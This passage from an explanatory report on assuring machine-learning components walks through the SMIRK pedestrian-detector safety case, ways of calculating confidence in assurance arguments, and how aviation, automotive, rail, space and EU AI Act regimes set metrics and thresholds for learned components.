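The system easily met the other two performance requirements. The largest error in a pedestrian's position was 12.8 cm, against a limit of 50 cm. The slowest image took 52 milliseconds to process, which is a rate of about 19 images a second, and the requirement was at least 10.

Borg and colleagues conclude that SMIRK meets all the requirements. The network alone produced too many false positives, and the guard corrected this. However, the fourth requirement, as written, allows more than one miss in at most 1% of five-image runs, while the test results use a limit of 3%. With the guard, SMIRK meets the 3% limit but not the 1% limit.

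### What the guard cost

The guard removed 307 false positives within 80 metres, but it also rejected 2,762 images in which the network had correctly found a pedestrian within 50 metres of the car. This raised the number of misses in that range from 165 to 2,927.

The verification images show three characters: a businesswoman, a child and a male construction worker. The construction worker accounts for 2,546 of these 2,762 rejections, or 92%. None of the three appeared in the training images. The people in those images wore only casual or business clothes, so the construction worker probably resembled them least.

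Each character appears in roughly 29,000 images within 50 metres, so the network and guard together miss the construction worker in about 9% of them, above the 7% limit. Borg and colleagues checked the requirements separately for children, whom they considered the most difficult group, and SMIRK missed only 0.81% of them within 50 metres. They did not make the same check for the construction worker, whose higher miss rate is not visible in the pooled figure of 3.2%.

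A wrong rejection can also affect later images, because SMIRK ignores an object for the rest of the encounter once the guard has rejected it.

Tests of the whole system did not reveal this weakness. The researchers chose 25 pedestrian scenarios from 2,430 possible combinations, so that every pair of conditions occurred at least once. SMIRK started to brake at the first opportunity in all 25, including four with the construction worker, but still hit the pedestrian in two of the 25. In one, a person 20 metres ahead ran towards a car travelling at 16 metres per second, which barely slowed before the impact. SMIRK also passed 25 slightly altered versions of these scenarios and never braked for the cubes, cones and other shapes in the remaining tests. Even if all 50 pedestrian scenarios were a random sample from the operational profile, they would support only a claim that SMIRK fails to brake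 in at most 6% of encounters.

### What the case does not establish

Borg and colleagues state that nobody should ever use SMIRK in a real vehicle, and that they have not systematically analysed how the case would transfer to one. They gave every simulated pedestrian the same radar signature and every other object a simple spherical one. Simulations contain only what someone scripts, so the network's exposure to objects other than pedestrians is very limited. Industrial partners also feared liability, so the project largely removed the record of who had contributed what. The researchers accept that this weakens the validity of their work.

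The 93% requirement comes from an example in the AMLAS guidance that only illustrates what a requirement might look like. The researchers confirmed that SMIRK could meet it, but they did not derive it from a tolerable level of harm. Meeting it therefore does not show that the risk is acceptable.

The images also provide less evidence than their number suggests, because the pedestrian images come from only 1,848 scripted encounters with three characters and are far from independent. An assurance case can therefore contain all 34 documents that AMLAS requires and still support only a narrow claim.

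### Confidence is not a failure rate

"The detector misses at most 1 pedestrian in 100,000 encounters" is a claim about how often the detector fails. Confidence in that claim is how strongly the evidence justifies believing it. *Assurance 2.0* (2020), a manifesto for a newer style of assurance case, similarly treats confidence in a numerical claim as uncertainty about the number.

Suppose a reviewer is 99% confident in the limit of 1 in 100,000 and knows nothing about the other 1%. In the worst case, the detector misses everyone if the claim is false. The chance of a miss in the next encounter could then be as high as:

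0.99 × 0.00001 + 0.01 × 1 ≈ 1%

If the reviewer were instead 99.9% confident in a limit of 1 in 1,000, the worst case would be 0.999 × 0.001 + 0.001 × 1 ≈ 0.2%. This less ambitious claim gives a better guarantee because the reviewer has less doubt about it. The worst case assumes that the detector misses everyone if the claim is wrong, which is unlikely for a real detector, but claiming a very low failure rate is still of little use when the doubt about the claim is thousands of times larger.

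The 95% confidence from a statistical test accounts only for the chance of an unlucky sample. Doubts about the side claims should further reduce confidence in the whole argument.

### Calculating confidence link by link

Herd, Kelly and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a compositional semantics for quantitative confidence assessment in assurance arguments*, propose a way to calculate it. They give each claim and piece of evidence an opinion like those in CUBICS, with values for belief, disbelief and uncertainty. Each link in the argument then becomes a mathematical operation:

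- **Support.** An opinion about a premise becomes an opinion about the conclusion. Assessors must state how far the conclusion would follow if the premise were true, and what they would believe if it were false.
- **AND.** The conclusion needs every subclaim, so the calculation multiplies the opinions.
- **OR.** Any one of the subclaims is enough.
- **Fusion.** Several sources support the same claim. Independent sources add to each other, while the calculation averages dependent ones.
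- **Assumption.** The claim holds only under a stated condition. Assessors can keep the condition attached or combine their opinion about it with the claim, but only once.

In the paper's worked example, the top claim needs two subclaims to be true. One subclaim is that the system's first hazard has been mitigated. Two lines of argument support it, but only one of them has any evidence. The other subclaim holds if either of two safety measures works.

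The researchers set every support link to a belief of 0.95 and an uncertainty of 0.05 if the premise is true, and to complete disbelief if it is false. In effect, each link multiplies the belief by 0.95 and moves the remaining belief into uncertainty.

| Element | Operation | Belief | Disbelief | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence 1 | Input | 0.90 | 0.00 | 0.10 |
| Evidence 2 | Input | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
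| Evidence 3 | Input | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Hazard argument A | Support from evidence 1 | 0.86 | 0.00 | 0.14 |
| Hazard argument B | No evidence | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| First hazard mitigated | Fusion of A and B, then support | 0.82 | 0.00 | 0.18 |
| Safety measure A works | Support from evidence 2 | 0.76 | 0.10 | 0.14 |
| Safety measure B works | Support from evidence 3 | 0.57 | 0.30 | 0.13 |
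| Second subclaim | OR, then support | 0.85 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| **Top claim** | AND, then support | **0.74** | **0.05** | **0.21** |

Multiplying the two beliefs gives 0.82 × 0.85 = 0.70 for the top claim. The AND operation also counts part of the uncertainty as belief, which raises the result to about 0.78, and the final link reduces it to 0.74. Perfect evidence would give a belief of 0.86 in the top claim, and no evidence would give complete uncertainty.

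A calculation like this can help a team find the weakest part of an argument. In the example, the evidence for safety measure B is poor, but this matters little because measure A has better support. The final 0.74 is harder to interpret because it depends on the value of 0.95, which the researchers chose for illustration. With the same evidence and rules, a value of 0.90 would give a top belief of about 0.6, and 0.99 would give about 0.84.

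The result also depends on how finely people divide the argument. If a team splits one step into two and gives each link a value of 0.95, the belief falls by another 5%. A team that spells out its reasoning more carefully could therefore get a lower score. Missing evidence, however, can leave the score unchanged. For example, hazard argument B has no support, yet fusing it with argument A does not change A's opinion.

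Other researchers use Dempster–Shafer theory, which also allows some belief to remain uncommitted. Herd and colleagues compare their method with one by Idmessaoud and colleagues, in which assessors record doubt about the link to the conclusion from each premise and from all the premises together. Idmessaoud and colleagues' method is more detailed, but assessors have to supply more numbers.

The standard Dempster–Shafer rule for combining sources can also give strange results when the sources conflict. Suppose one analyst is 99% sure that a fault is in the camera, another is 99% sure that it is in the radar, and each gives the remaining 1% to the software. The rule discards every combination in which they disagree, so the combined result assigns 100% to the software, which both analysts thought very unlikely to be at fault.

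### Objections to confidence calculations

In *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*, NASA researchers Graydon and Holloway (2016) examined published methods. They knew of little evidence that any of the methods would give trustworthy results when safety practitioners used it. Those who proposed the methods had usually presented an example in which the calculation gave a plausible answer, rather than testing the methods in controlled experiments or on historical cases.

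Graydon and Holloway examined 12 proposed methods, according to Rushby (2017). They found that the methods could produce implausible results in some cases. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) reports their conclusion that the methods "require further validation" before they are recommended for decisions about fielding critical systems.

Bloomfield and Rushby reply that these findings should not apply to their probabilistic method in Assurance 2.0. They calculate confidence conservatively, and only for arguments that reviewers have already judged valid and sound, so a high number cannot make up for a bad argument. But the hardest decision, whether the argument is sound, still depends on people's judgement.

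Rushby also gives a reason to want a measure of confidence. Aviation software guidance sets 71 objectives for the most critical software and only 26 for software at Level D, three levels lower. If the full set produces a compelling case, regulators need some idea of how much confidence they lose by dropping 45 objectives.

*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* cites interviews with 19 practitioners that revealed scepticism about the existing numerical methods. Herd and colleagues accept that few people use such methods, and name the extra work and lack of guidance as the main concerns. Their own evidence is a single illustrative example, the kind of evidence Graydon and Holloway had criticised ten years earlier.

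### Searching for reasons the argument could be wrong

Assurance 2.0 relies mainly on a search for defeaters, which are reasons why a claim, a piece of evidence or a step in the argument could be wrong. Safety engineers have always looked for such problems, but they often fix them without leaving a record. *Assurance 2.0* requires the case to include each defeater and how the team handled it, so that reviewers can see which doubts were considered. The aim is an argument close to a deductive proof, in which the top claim must be true if all the supporting claims are.

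A team can deal with a defeater by finding evidence against it, by changing the system or the claim, or by accepting it as a remaining doubt. The SMIRK case could have recorded these:

| Possible defeater | Status |
|---|---|
| The network may have memorised the characters it was tested on | Largely answered, because the verification images show different characters |
| The guard may reject people who look unlike the training characters | Confirmed by the results for the construction worker, so the team would have to improve the guard or narrow the claim |
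| The simulated radar signatures may be unrealistic | Open, and in need of a sensor expert's judgement |

Some doubts always remain. In slides on the method, NCC Group (2024) recommends assessing how likely each one is and what its consequences would be. For an overall figure, it proposes a "conservative sum of doubts". If a conclusion needs several claims, the doubt about the conclusion is at most the sum of the doubts about the claims, whether or not the claims are independent.

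If all uncertainty in the worked example from Herd and colleagues is counted as doubt, the sum gives a confidence of at least 45% in the top claim, compared with a belief of 0.74. The sum gives a lower figure because it does not assume independence. In a large case, the sum can become uninformative. With 20 necessary claims and a 5% doubt about each, the total reaches 100%. Keeping the total at 5% would allow a doubt of only 0.25% about each claim.

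NCC Group says these calculations are meant for exploring trade-offs, not for deciding whether a system is safe enough. Evaluators must still state in writing whether they judge it adequately safe.

A team searching for defeaters, like one searching for hazards, can record only the problems it thinks of. It also cannot measure confidence by counting the defeaters it removes. Removing nine out of ten does not justify 90% confidence, because the tenth may be enough to make the claim false.

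### When two pieces of evidence share an assumption

Independent evidence can build confidence quickly, but apparently independent tests may rely on the same hidden assumption. Suppose assessors initially give a detector a 50% chance of being good enough, then test it in a simulator. A good detector always passes. If the simulator is realistic, a bad detector has a 10% chance of passing each test. But there is a 10% chance that the simulator makes pedestrians too easy to see, in which case a bad detector passes every test.

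A bad detector therefore passes any single test with a probability of 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 1 = 19%. If assessors treat two tests as independent, they calculate 0.19 × 0.19 = 3.6% for both. The correct probability is three times as high:

0.9 × 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 1 = 10.9%

The table shows the resulting confidence that the detector is good enough.

| Tests passed | If assessors assume independence | With the shared simulator |
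|---|---|---|
| 1 | 84.0% | 84.0% |
| 2 | 96.5% | 90.2% |
| 3 | 99.3% | 90.8% |
| Any larger number | Approaches 100% | Never above 90.9% |

After the second test, more tests in the same simulator add almost nothing. Checking the simulator against real images would be more useful.

SMIRK has this problem because its image tests and braking tests, which look like two kinds of evidence, use the same simulator. Borg and colleagues had earlier found that very similar scenarios can produce considerably different results in different simulators, which casts serious doubt on the assumption.

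Herd and colleagues acknowledge that evidence is often not independent, for example when several metrics use the same data set. Suppose a detector passes 98 tests without a failure, which gives a belief of 0.98 and an uncertainty of 0.02. If a team calculates two metrics from these tests and fuses them as independent, the calculation counts 196 successes, and the uncertainty falls to 0.01 without any new evidence. Averaging the two would leave the uncertainty at 0.02, but the team has to know that the data overlap to choose averaging.

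Parts of a system can share assumptions too. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* notes that redundant components may depend on the same software, calibration or power supply. It also notes that components that each pass verification can form an unsafe system if their assumptions conflict. For example, a detector's tests may assume that the car travels at no more than 60 km/h, while the speed controller's tests allow 80 km/h.

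### When the component is a general-purpose model

A pedestrian detector has one task, and its developers know which answers are correct. Some systems now contain a general-purpose model, such as a large language model, that can attempt many tasks. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes three differences between these kinds of system that affect the assurance case.

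Developers discover many of a general-purpose model's abilities only after training. AMLAS starts with the component's role in known hazards, but a language model may have harmful abilities that its developers did not intend. A case may therefore need to argue that the model cannot do something, such as help with a cyberattack. The evidence is usually that testers tried and failed to make it do so. Testers might succeed later with better prompts, additional tools or further training, so each is a possible defeater.

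There may also be no agreed correct answers. In one case study, a system helps a government evaluate tenders, and experts can reasonably disagree about which bid is best. Developers may then have to compare the system with existing practice. Suppose the system agrees with an expert panel on 90% of tenders, and two expert panels also agree with each other on 90%. This is some evidence that the system is no worse than a panel, but developers would still not know how often either makes a bad choice. The people or systems used as the baseline may also never have had a formal safety assessment.

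Finally, another company often maintains the model and may update it without notice. The people responsible for the system then cannot guarantee the side claim that the tested and deployed models are the same. After an update, they may not know that their test results describe an older version.

Lee and colleagues propose connecting the claims to continuous evaluation and live metrics, so that the assurance case changes with the system. They also suggest a registry in which oversight bodies could compare successive versions. But automatic tests after each update cover only the abilities and failures developers already know how to test for.

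## What standards and regulators require to be measured

Most standards and regulators tell developers of learned components to choose metrics, set thresholds and test against them, but very few supply a threshold. Their other requirements differ more, since aviation authorities want evidence for a list of objectives or characteristics, while the main standards for automated driving call for an assurance case. Several of the most important documents were still drafts in December 2026.

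### EASA's objectives for aviation

EASA's *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications*, published in March 2024, covers systems that assist people (Level 1) and systems that decide or act under human oversight (Level 2). EASA uses the guidance, which is not law, to set conditions for early applicants.

The applicant chooses the metrics and thresholds. If the safety assessment is numerical, the metrics must give a conservative estimate of how often each kind of failure will occur. EASA suggests one way to get there:

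1. Describe the component's inputs and outputs and list the ways it can fail.
2. Choose metrics, and set early thresholds that would meet the safety objectives.
3. Add a margin for the generalisation gap, which is the difference between the error on training data and the error on new data.
4. Convert the metrics, with their margins, into failure probabilities.
5. Calculate how the conventional software that processes the output changes these probabilities.
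6. Find the operating conditions where errors are unusually common, and restrict or protect the system there.

Suppose a component misses 0.5% of signs in its training data, and its miss rate on new data could be up to 0.3 percentage points higher. The safety assessment then has to use a miss rate of 0.8%. If the limit is 0.7%, the applicant can constrain the training to reduce the gap between the two rates, or redesign the system to tolerate more misses.

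EASA warns that these errors are averages, so the last step matters. The third step is the hardest to carry out because the MLEAP project found that theoretical bounds on the gap were inconclusive for deep networks. EASA also acknowledges that linking probability in machine learning to safety analysis needs further research.

The guidance also covers the period after approval. Applicants must define metrics, target values, thresholds and evaluation periods to check that their design assumptions still hold in service. These serve as safety performance indicators, although the guidance does not call them that.

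EASA also limits how critical a learned component may be. Development assurance levels for aircraft run from A, for items whose failure could be catastrophic, down to E, for those with no effect on safety. EASA will not initially accept learned components that contain items at level A or B. Applicants also cannot lower an item's level just because it is one part of the component.

EASA has begun to turn this guidance into rules. In November 2025 it proposed general specifications for trustworthy AI, which it presents as aviation's response to the EU AI Act. A second proposal, planned for 2026, would adapt the specifications to each area of aviation, according to Avionics and Testing Innovations' *EASA's first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation is now open*. In June 2026 EASA also released a draft third issue of the guidance, which extends it to reinforcement learning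 and more highly automated systems, including operations with no human user present (EASA, 2026). The comment period closed on 12 August.

### The joint standard, ED-324

Airlines fly between jurisdictions, so manufacturers want one standard that both European and American authorities accept. A joint committee of two standards bodies, EUROCAE and SAE International, has been working on one since 2019. The standard is numbered ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States.

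The new standard, ED-324, would fit between the standard aircraft makers already follow for developing whole systems and those they follow for software and electronic hardware. It covers the "machine learning constituent", which consists of one or more models and the data processing they need. Engineers treat this as a single unit for assurance.

At the system level, engineers first assess the hazards, then set requirements for the machine learning constituent's performance and data. Developers collect data, train the model and verify it against those requirements. They then install it on the aircraft's computer under the existing software and hardware standards. Training usually happens on much more powerful machines, so they also have to show that the installed model performs as well as the trained one. *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* (Bezzecchi, Fabre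 and Cofer) explains that engineers can check this only after integration, not on a software or hardware item alone.

The assurance level determines which objectives developers must meet and what evidence they must produce, but not the permitted error rate. A level C component and a level D component could have the same miss-rate limit, but the level C component's developers would have to do more to show that they had developed it properly.

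Committee slides on the draft *ARP6983 / ED-324* (SAE International and EUROCAE, 2025) describe a deployed model as software that is either correct and qualified or incorrect and not qualified. They also equate safety in machine learning with meeting performance thresholds and accepting some error. If the limit is 2% and the model misses 1.5% of cases, the model is correct in this sense, and a single miss is not a software defect.

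The first issue of the standard covers only models that learn from labelled data before deployment and then stop learning. For aircraft, it allows these models only up to level C, which matches EASA's limit. For air traffic control, the draft conflicts with EASA's 2024 guidance. Ground systems use two other scales, on which 1 is the strictest level. The draft allows assurance level 3 on one and software assurance level 2 on the other, but EASA's guidance excludes both. Unless one of the documents changes, a ground system could follow the standard and still be too critical for EASA to accept.

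Publication of ED-324 has slipped repeatedly. An older EUROCAE page gave a target of December 2025. By August 2025, when EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025) invited comments on the draft, the target was June 2026. The committee was then still working through about 1,800 comments from an SAE ballot. The committee's current page, EUROCAE's *WG-114*, still lists ED-324 as a draft, with a target of 31 December 2026. Supporting information and worked use cases are due in June 2027.

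### The FAA's case-by-case approach

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) prefers to learn from individual applications before it writes general rules. Bezzecchi and colleagues describe an early application from Collins Aerospace, which used a small neural network to recommend cruising altitudes to pilots, in place of an algorithm that needed more computing power. Because the pilot makes the decision, the function has a low design assurance level, D. Collins submitted the network's design and operating conditions, an account of its data and training, and test results. The FAA then agreed on what evidence would show compliance.

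This was a favourable case because engineers could presumably get the correct answer for any input they chose from the existing algorithm that the network replaced, whereas a pedestrian detector has no such reference.

The FAA has told industry that applicants will need to set requirements for six characteristics of a trained model and show that the deployed system meets them:

- precision, meaning how closely the output agrees with the expected output in the data
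- behaviour, both inside and outside the operational design domain
- expected error on new inputs
- level of confidence in the output
- sensitivity to changes in the input
- completeness of the data across the valid range of inputs

"Precision" here has neither of the two meanings given earlier. The FAA gives no required value for any of the six.

### Road vehicles

ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence*, published in December 2024, is the car industry's main voluntary guidance on learned components. It extends two older standards, ISO 26262, which covers hazards from malfunctions, and ISO 21448, which covers hazards from systems that work as designed but are not good enough for the situation. A detector that misses a wheelchair user because of gaps in its training data falls mainly under ISO 21448.

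Under ISO/PAS 8800, developers derive safety requirements for the AI system from those for the vehicle. They then build an assurance argument from evidence about the data, the design, the tests and the system's operation. They choose the metrics and targets themselves.

UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products, first appeared in 2020 and is also voluntary. It requires a safety case for the whole product, lists topics that the case must address and calls for safety performance indicators in service. It sets no minimum score for perception. The developers of the braking function could claim at most 1 miss in 100,000 encounters, but they would have to justify that limit, and an independent assessor would check their reasoning.

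United Nations regulations are binding in countries that apply them, and some set numerical requirements. Regulation No. 157 covers systems that keep a car in its lane on motorways without the driver's constant attention. If a system operates at up to 60 km/h, its sensors must be able to detect objects up to at least 46 metres ahead, a distance the car covers in about 2.8 seconds at top speed. The car must also avoid hitting an unobstructed pedestrian who crosses its path at up to 5 km/h.

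These numbers apply to the sensing system and the vehicle. A network could detect pedestrians at 46 metres and still miss one in 100. A few successful test-track runs would probably not reveal these misses, so authorities also audit the manufacturer's safety documentation.

A UN working party approved a draft of a broader regulation on automated driving systems in January 2026. Manufacturers would need a safety management system, a safety case, tests and in-service monitoring. The draft compares the driving system with a competent and careful human driver, so someone still has to turn that comparison into a limit for the detector.

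### Industry, railways and space

IEC 61508, the general standard for electronic safety systems in industry, uses safety integrity levels like those for railways. Lefebvre Renard and colleagues cite examples from the Copenhagen Metro, where door control is at level 3 and the interlocking that keeps trains apart is at level 4.

ISO/IEC TR 5469 (2024) is a technical report, so it gives advice on using AI in critical systems but sets no requirements. It raises a problem with code coverage, the share of a program that tests have exercised. Bezzecchi and colleagues explain that this measure fails for neural networks because every input activates all the neurons to some degree, so a single test can achieve 100% coverage. ISO/IEC TR 5469 instead recommends protective system designs, robust training and runtime monitoring, but it does not recommend an error rate.

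Its more detailed successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440, was still under development when Lefebvre Renard and colleagues wrote in 2026. They conclude that laws and standards do not yet give clear guidelines for safety-critical AI on railways. They also say that railways currently use AI only where safety does not depend on it.

The European Cooperation for Space Standardization (ECSS) writes standards for European space projects. As a rule of thumb, its *Machine learning handbook* (2024) advises engineers to consider an F1 score above 0.9 very good and to discard algorithms that score below 0.8. It adds that the acceptable level depends heavily on the application and how critical the algorithm is.

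This rule is a poor basis for a safety requirement. A detector that never raises a false alarm but misses 18% of pedestrians has an F1 of 0.9. The score also depends on how common the hazard is in the test. The component in the earlier example, with 99% recall and a 1% false-alarm rate, has an F1 of 0.99 if half the test cases are hazards and 0.17 if one in 1,000 is. Under the handbook's rule, the same component would count as very good on the first test and have to be discarded on the second.

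The ECSS handbook is guidance and does not cover software in the most critical category. For other projects, it recommends a "safety cage" design, in which guards surround the learned component.

### Article 15 of the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act applies to many industries. Article 15 requires providers of high-risk systems to achieve an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout the system's life. Providers must state the accuracy levels and metrics in the instructions for use. Systems must be as resilient as possible to errors and faults, and must resist attacks such as training data tampering and adversarial examples.

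The article contains no formula or minimum value. Under Article 9, providers must test their systems against metrics and probabilistic thresholds that they choose themselves before testing, so they cannot set a pass mark after seeing the results. The Act requires technical documentation and a conformity assessment, but not an assurance case.

Article 15 does not apply directly to aircraft, cars or trains, but EU lawmakers must take its requirements into account when they write rules for those sectors. EASA's 2025 proposal is the first step toward such rules for aviation.

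Harmonised standards are supposed to give "appropriate" a more definite meaning. A provider that follows one can presume that its system complies with the corresponding requirements. The European Commission requested the standards in May 2023, according to the European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026). The standards bodies CEN and CENELEC missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and in October 2025 they announced exceptional measures to speed up the work (CEN and CENELEC, 2025). A year later they had published one harmonised standard, on quality management systems.

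The standards closest to Article 15 are less advanced. CEN and CENELEC originally planned to cover accuracy and robustness together. DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework*, a German project listing, shows that work on a separate accuracy standard began only on 4 August 2026, and DIN gives the same date for one on robustness. A cybersecurity standard is further along, and CEN and CENELEC sent a full draft, *Artificial intelligence* (2026), to their members for comment in May.

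The accuracy standard will probably not set a minimum score. According to StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework*, the standard is not specific to any sector, and one miss rate could hardly suit both a recruitment tool and a power grid. The standard could still specify how providers calculate and report accuracy, so that buyers can compare products.

The high-risk rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but partly because of these delays, an amendment that came into force on 27 July postponed them. The new dates are 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, including those in critical infrastructure, and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The Commission had proposed tying the start to the availability of standards. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) notes that lawmakers chose fixed dates instead, which means the rules could take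 effect before the standards are ready.

These committees could considerably influence what counts as accurate enough. On 27 November 2026, the EU's ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission to make the committees' work more transparent (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

### The regimes compared

| Regime | What developers specify | What they measure | Who sets the threshold | Assurance case required? |
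|---|---|---|---|---|
| EASA guidance | Operating conditions, failure modes and metrics | Performance, robustness and generalisation, then performance in service | Applicant, subject to EASA's approval | No, evidence for each objective |
| ED-324 draft | Performance and data requirements | Data, trained model and installed model | Applicant, from the system's safety assessment | No, evidence for each objective |
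| FAA | Requirements for six characteristics | The same six, for the deployed system | Applicant, in agreement with the FAA | No, an agreed means of compliance |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | Safety requirements for the AI system | Whether the system meets them | Developer | Yes |
| UL 4600 | Safety claims for the whole product | Evidence for the claims, and safety performance indicators | Developer, with an independent assessor | Yes |
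| UN Regulation No. 157 | Operating conditions and detection range | Vehicle behaviour in set scenarios | The regulation, for the vehicle and its sensors | No, but authorities audit safety documents |
| UN draft on automated driving | Operating conditions and safety claims | Vehicle behaviour in tests and in service | Manufacturer, relative to a careful human driver | Yes |
| ISO/IEC TR 5469 | Safety function and protective design (advice only) | Left to the developer | Developer, within the limit for the whole function | No |
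| ECSS handbook | Operating conditions and metrics (advice only) | Data quality and model performance | Each project, with a rule of thumb for F1 | No |
| EU AI Act | Metrics and thresholds, before testing | Accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity | Provider | No, technical documentation |

In the table, only the handbook's F1 scores set a number for how often a learned component may be wrong, and they are not binding. The UN can set numbers for a vehicle because Regulation No. 157 covers one narrow function and inspectors need to decide whether each car passes. Safety integrity levels and aviation's failure rates are also numerical, but they apply to a whole function or failure condition.

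Leaving the component's limit to the developer makes sense because the right limit depends on the rest of the system. The braking detector is allowed to miss 1 pedestrian in 100,000 because the radar catches 99 out of 100 of the pedestrians the detector misses. If the radar caught only 9 out of 10, the detector's limit would have to be 1 in a million. A single regulatory limit for all detectors would be too strict for some cars and too lenient for others.

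The drawback is that developers set the criteria their own systems must meet. Aviation authorities reduce this problem by approving each applicant's proposal, and UL 4600 reduces it by using an independent assessor. Regulators could also fix the tolerable harm from the whole system and require developers to show how they derived the component's limit from it. Two companies with different sensors would then have different detector limits but the same safety target.

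### Process or demonstrated performance

Regulators also disagree about how much weight to give a component's development process relative to its measured performance. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, the FAA is concerned that ED-324 emphasises development processes over evaluation of the deployed model. EASA is more worried that the standard will arrive too late for its rulemaking.

The best argument for prescribing a process is that a test result depends on the quality of the data behind it. If developers let test images leak into the training set, or forgot to include wheelchair users in the data, the score will overstate the component's performance. Records of how they collected, labelled and separated the data can expose such mistakes. Testing alone also cannot establish very low failure rates, so authorities have long relied on a controlled process for conventional aircraft software.

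The best argument for requiring performance measurements is that relying on the process made sense only because it produced code that reviewers could understand. Two teams could train a network by following the same steps and get components that fail on different people, and reviewers could not tell this from the teams' records. SMIRK's safety case followed AMLAS in full, but only the test results showed that SMIRK's guard often rejected the construction worker.

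How much performance testing can show depends on the severity of the failure. This table applies the 3 ÷ *p* rule to aviation's usual limits for each kind of failure condition. Pai expects regulators to extend these limits to learned components.

| Failure condition | Usual assurance level | Highest average rate per flight hour | Failure-free hours for 95% confidence | Within the ED-324 draft? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
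| Minor | D | 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | Yes |
| Major | C | 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | Yes |
| Hazardous | B | 1 in 10 million | 30 million | No |
| Catastrophic | A | 1 in 1 billion | 3 billion | No |

A fleet of 100 aircraft flying 10 hours a day would complete 300,000 hours in 300 days, but would need 82 years for 30 million. The FAA's demand for demonstrated performance is therefore realistic at the levels that ED-324 covers, though expensive at level C. Tests alone cannot supply the evidence at levels A and B. Before regulators accept learned components at those levels, they will need either a process that justifies much stronger prior confidence or a system design in which the safety claim depends on a conventional guard.

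The two sides' positions also overlap. The committee calls its draft performance-based, and the FAA's six characteristics include the completeness of the data, which concerns process. Assessors of the braking detector should use performance evidence to judge whether the miss rate is low enough and process evidence to judge whether to believe the measurement.

Until the authorities agree, companies that want to sell in both markets may have to prepare two sets of evidence. Bezzecchi and colleagues, who all work for aircraft or equipment manufacturers, warn that the cost could keep machine learning out of aircraft altogether. They recommend joint pilot projects and mutual recognition of approvals under the existing safety agreement between the US and the EU.
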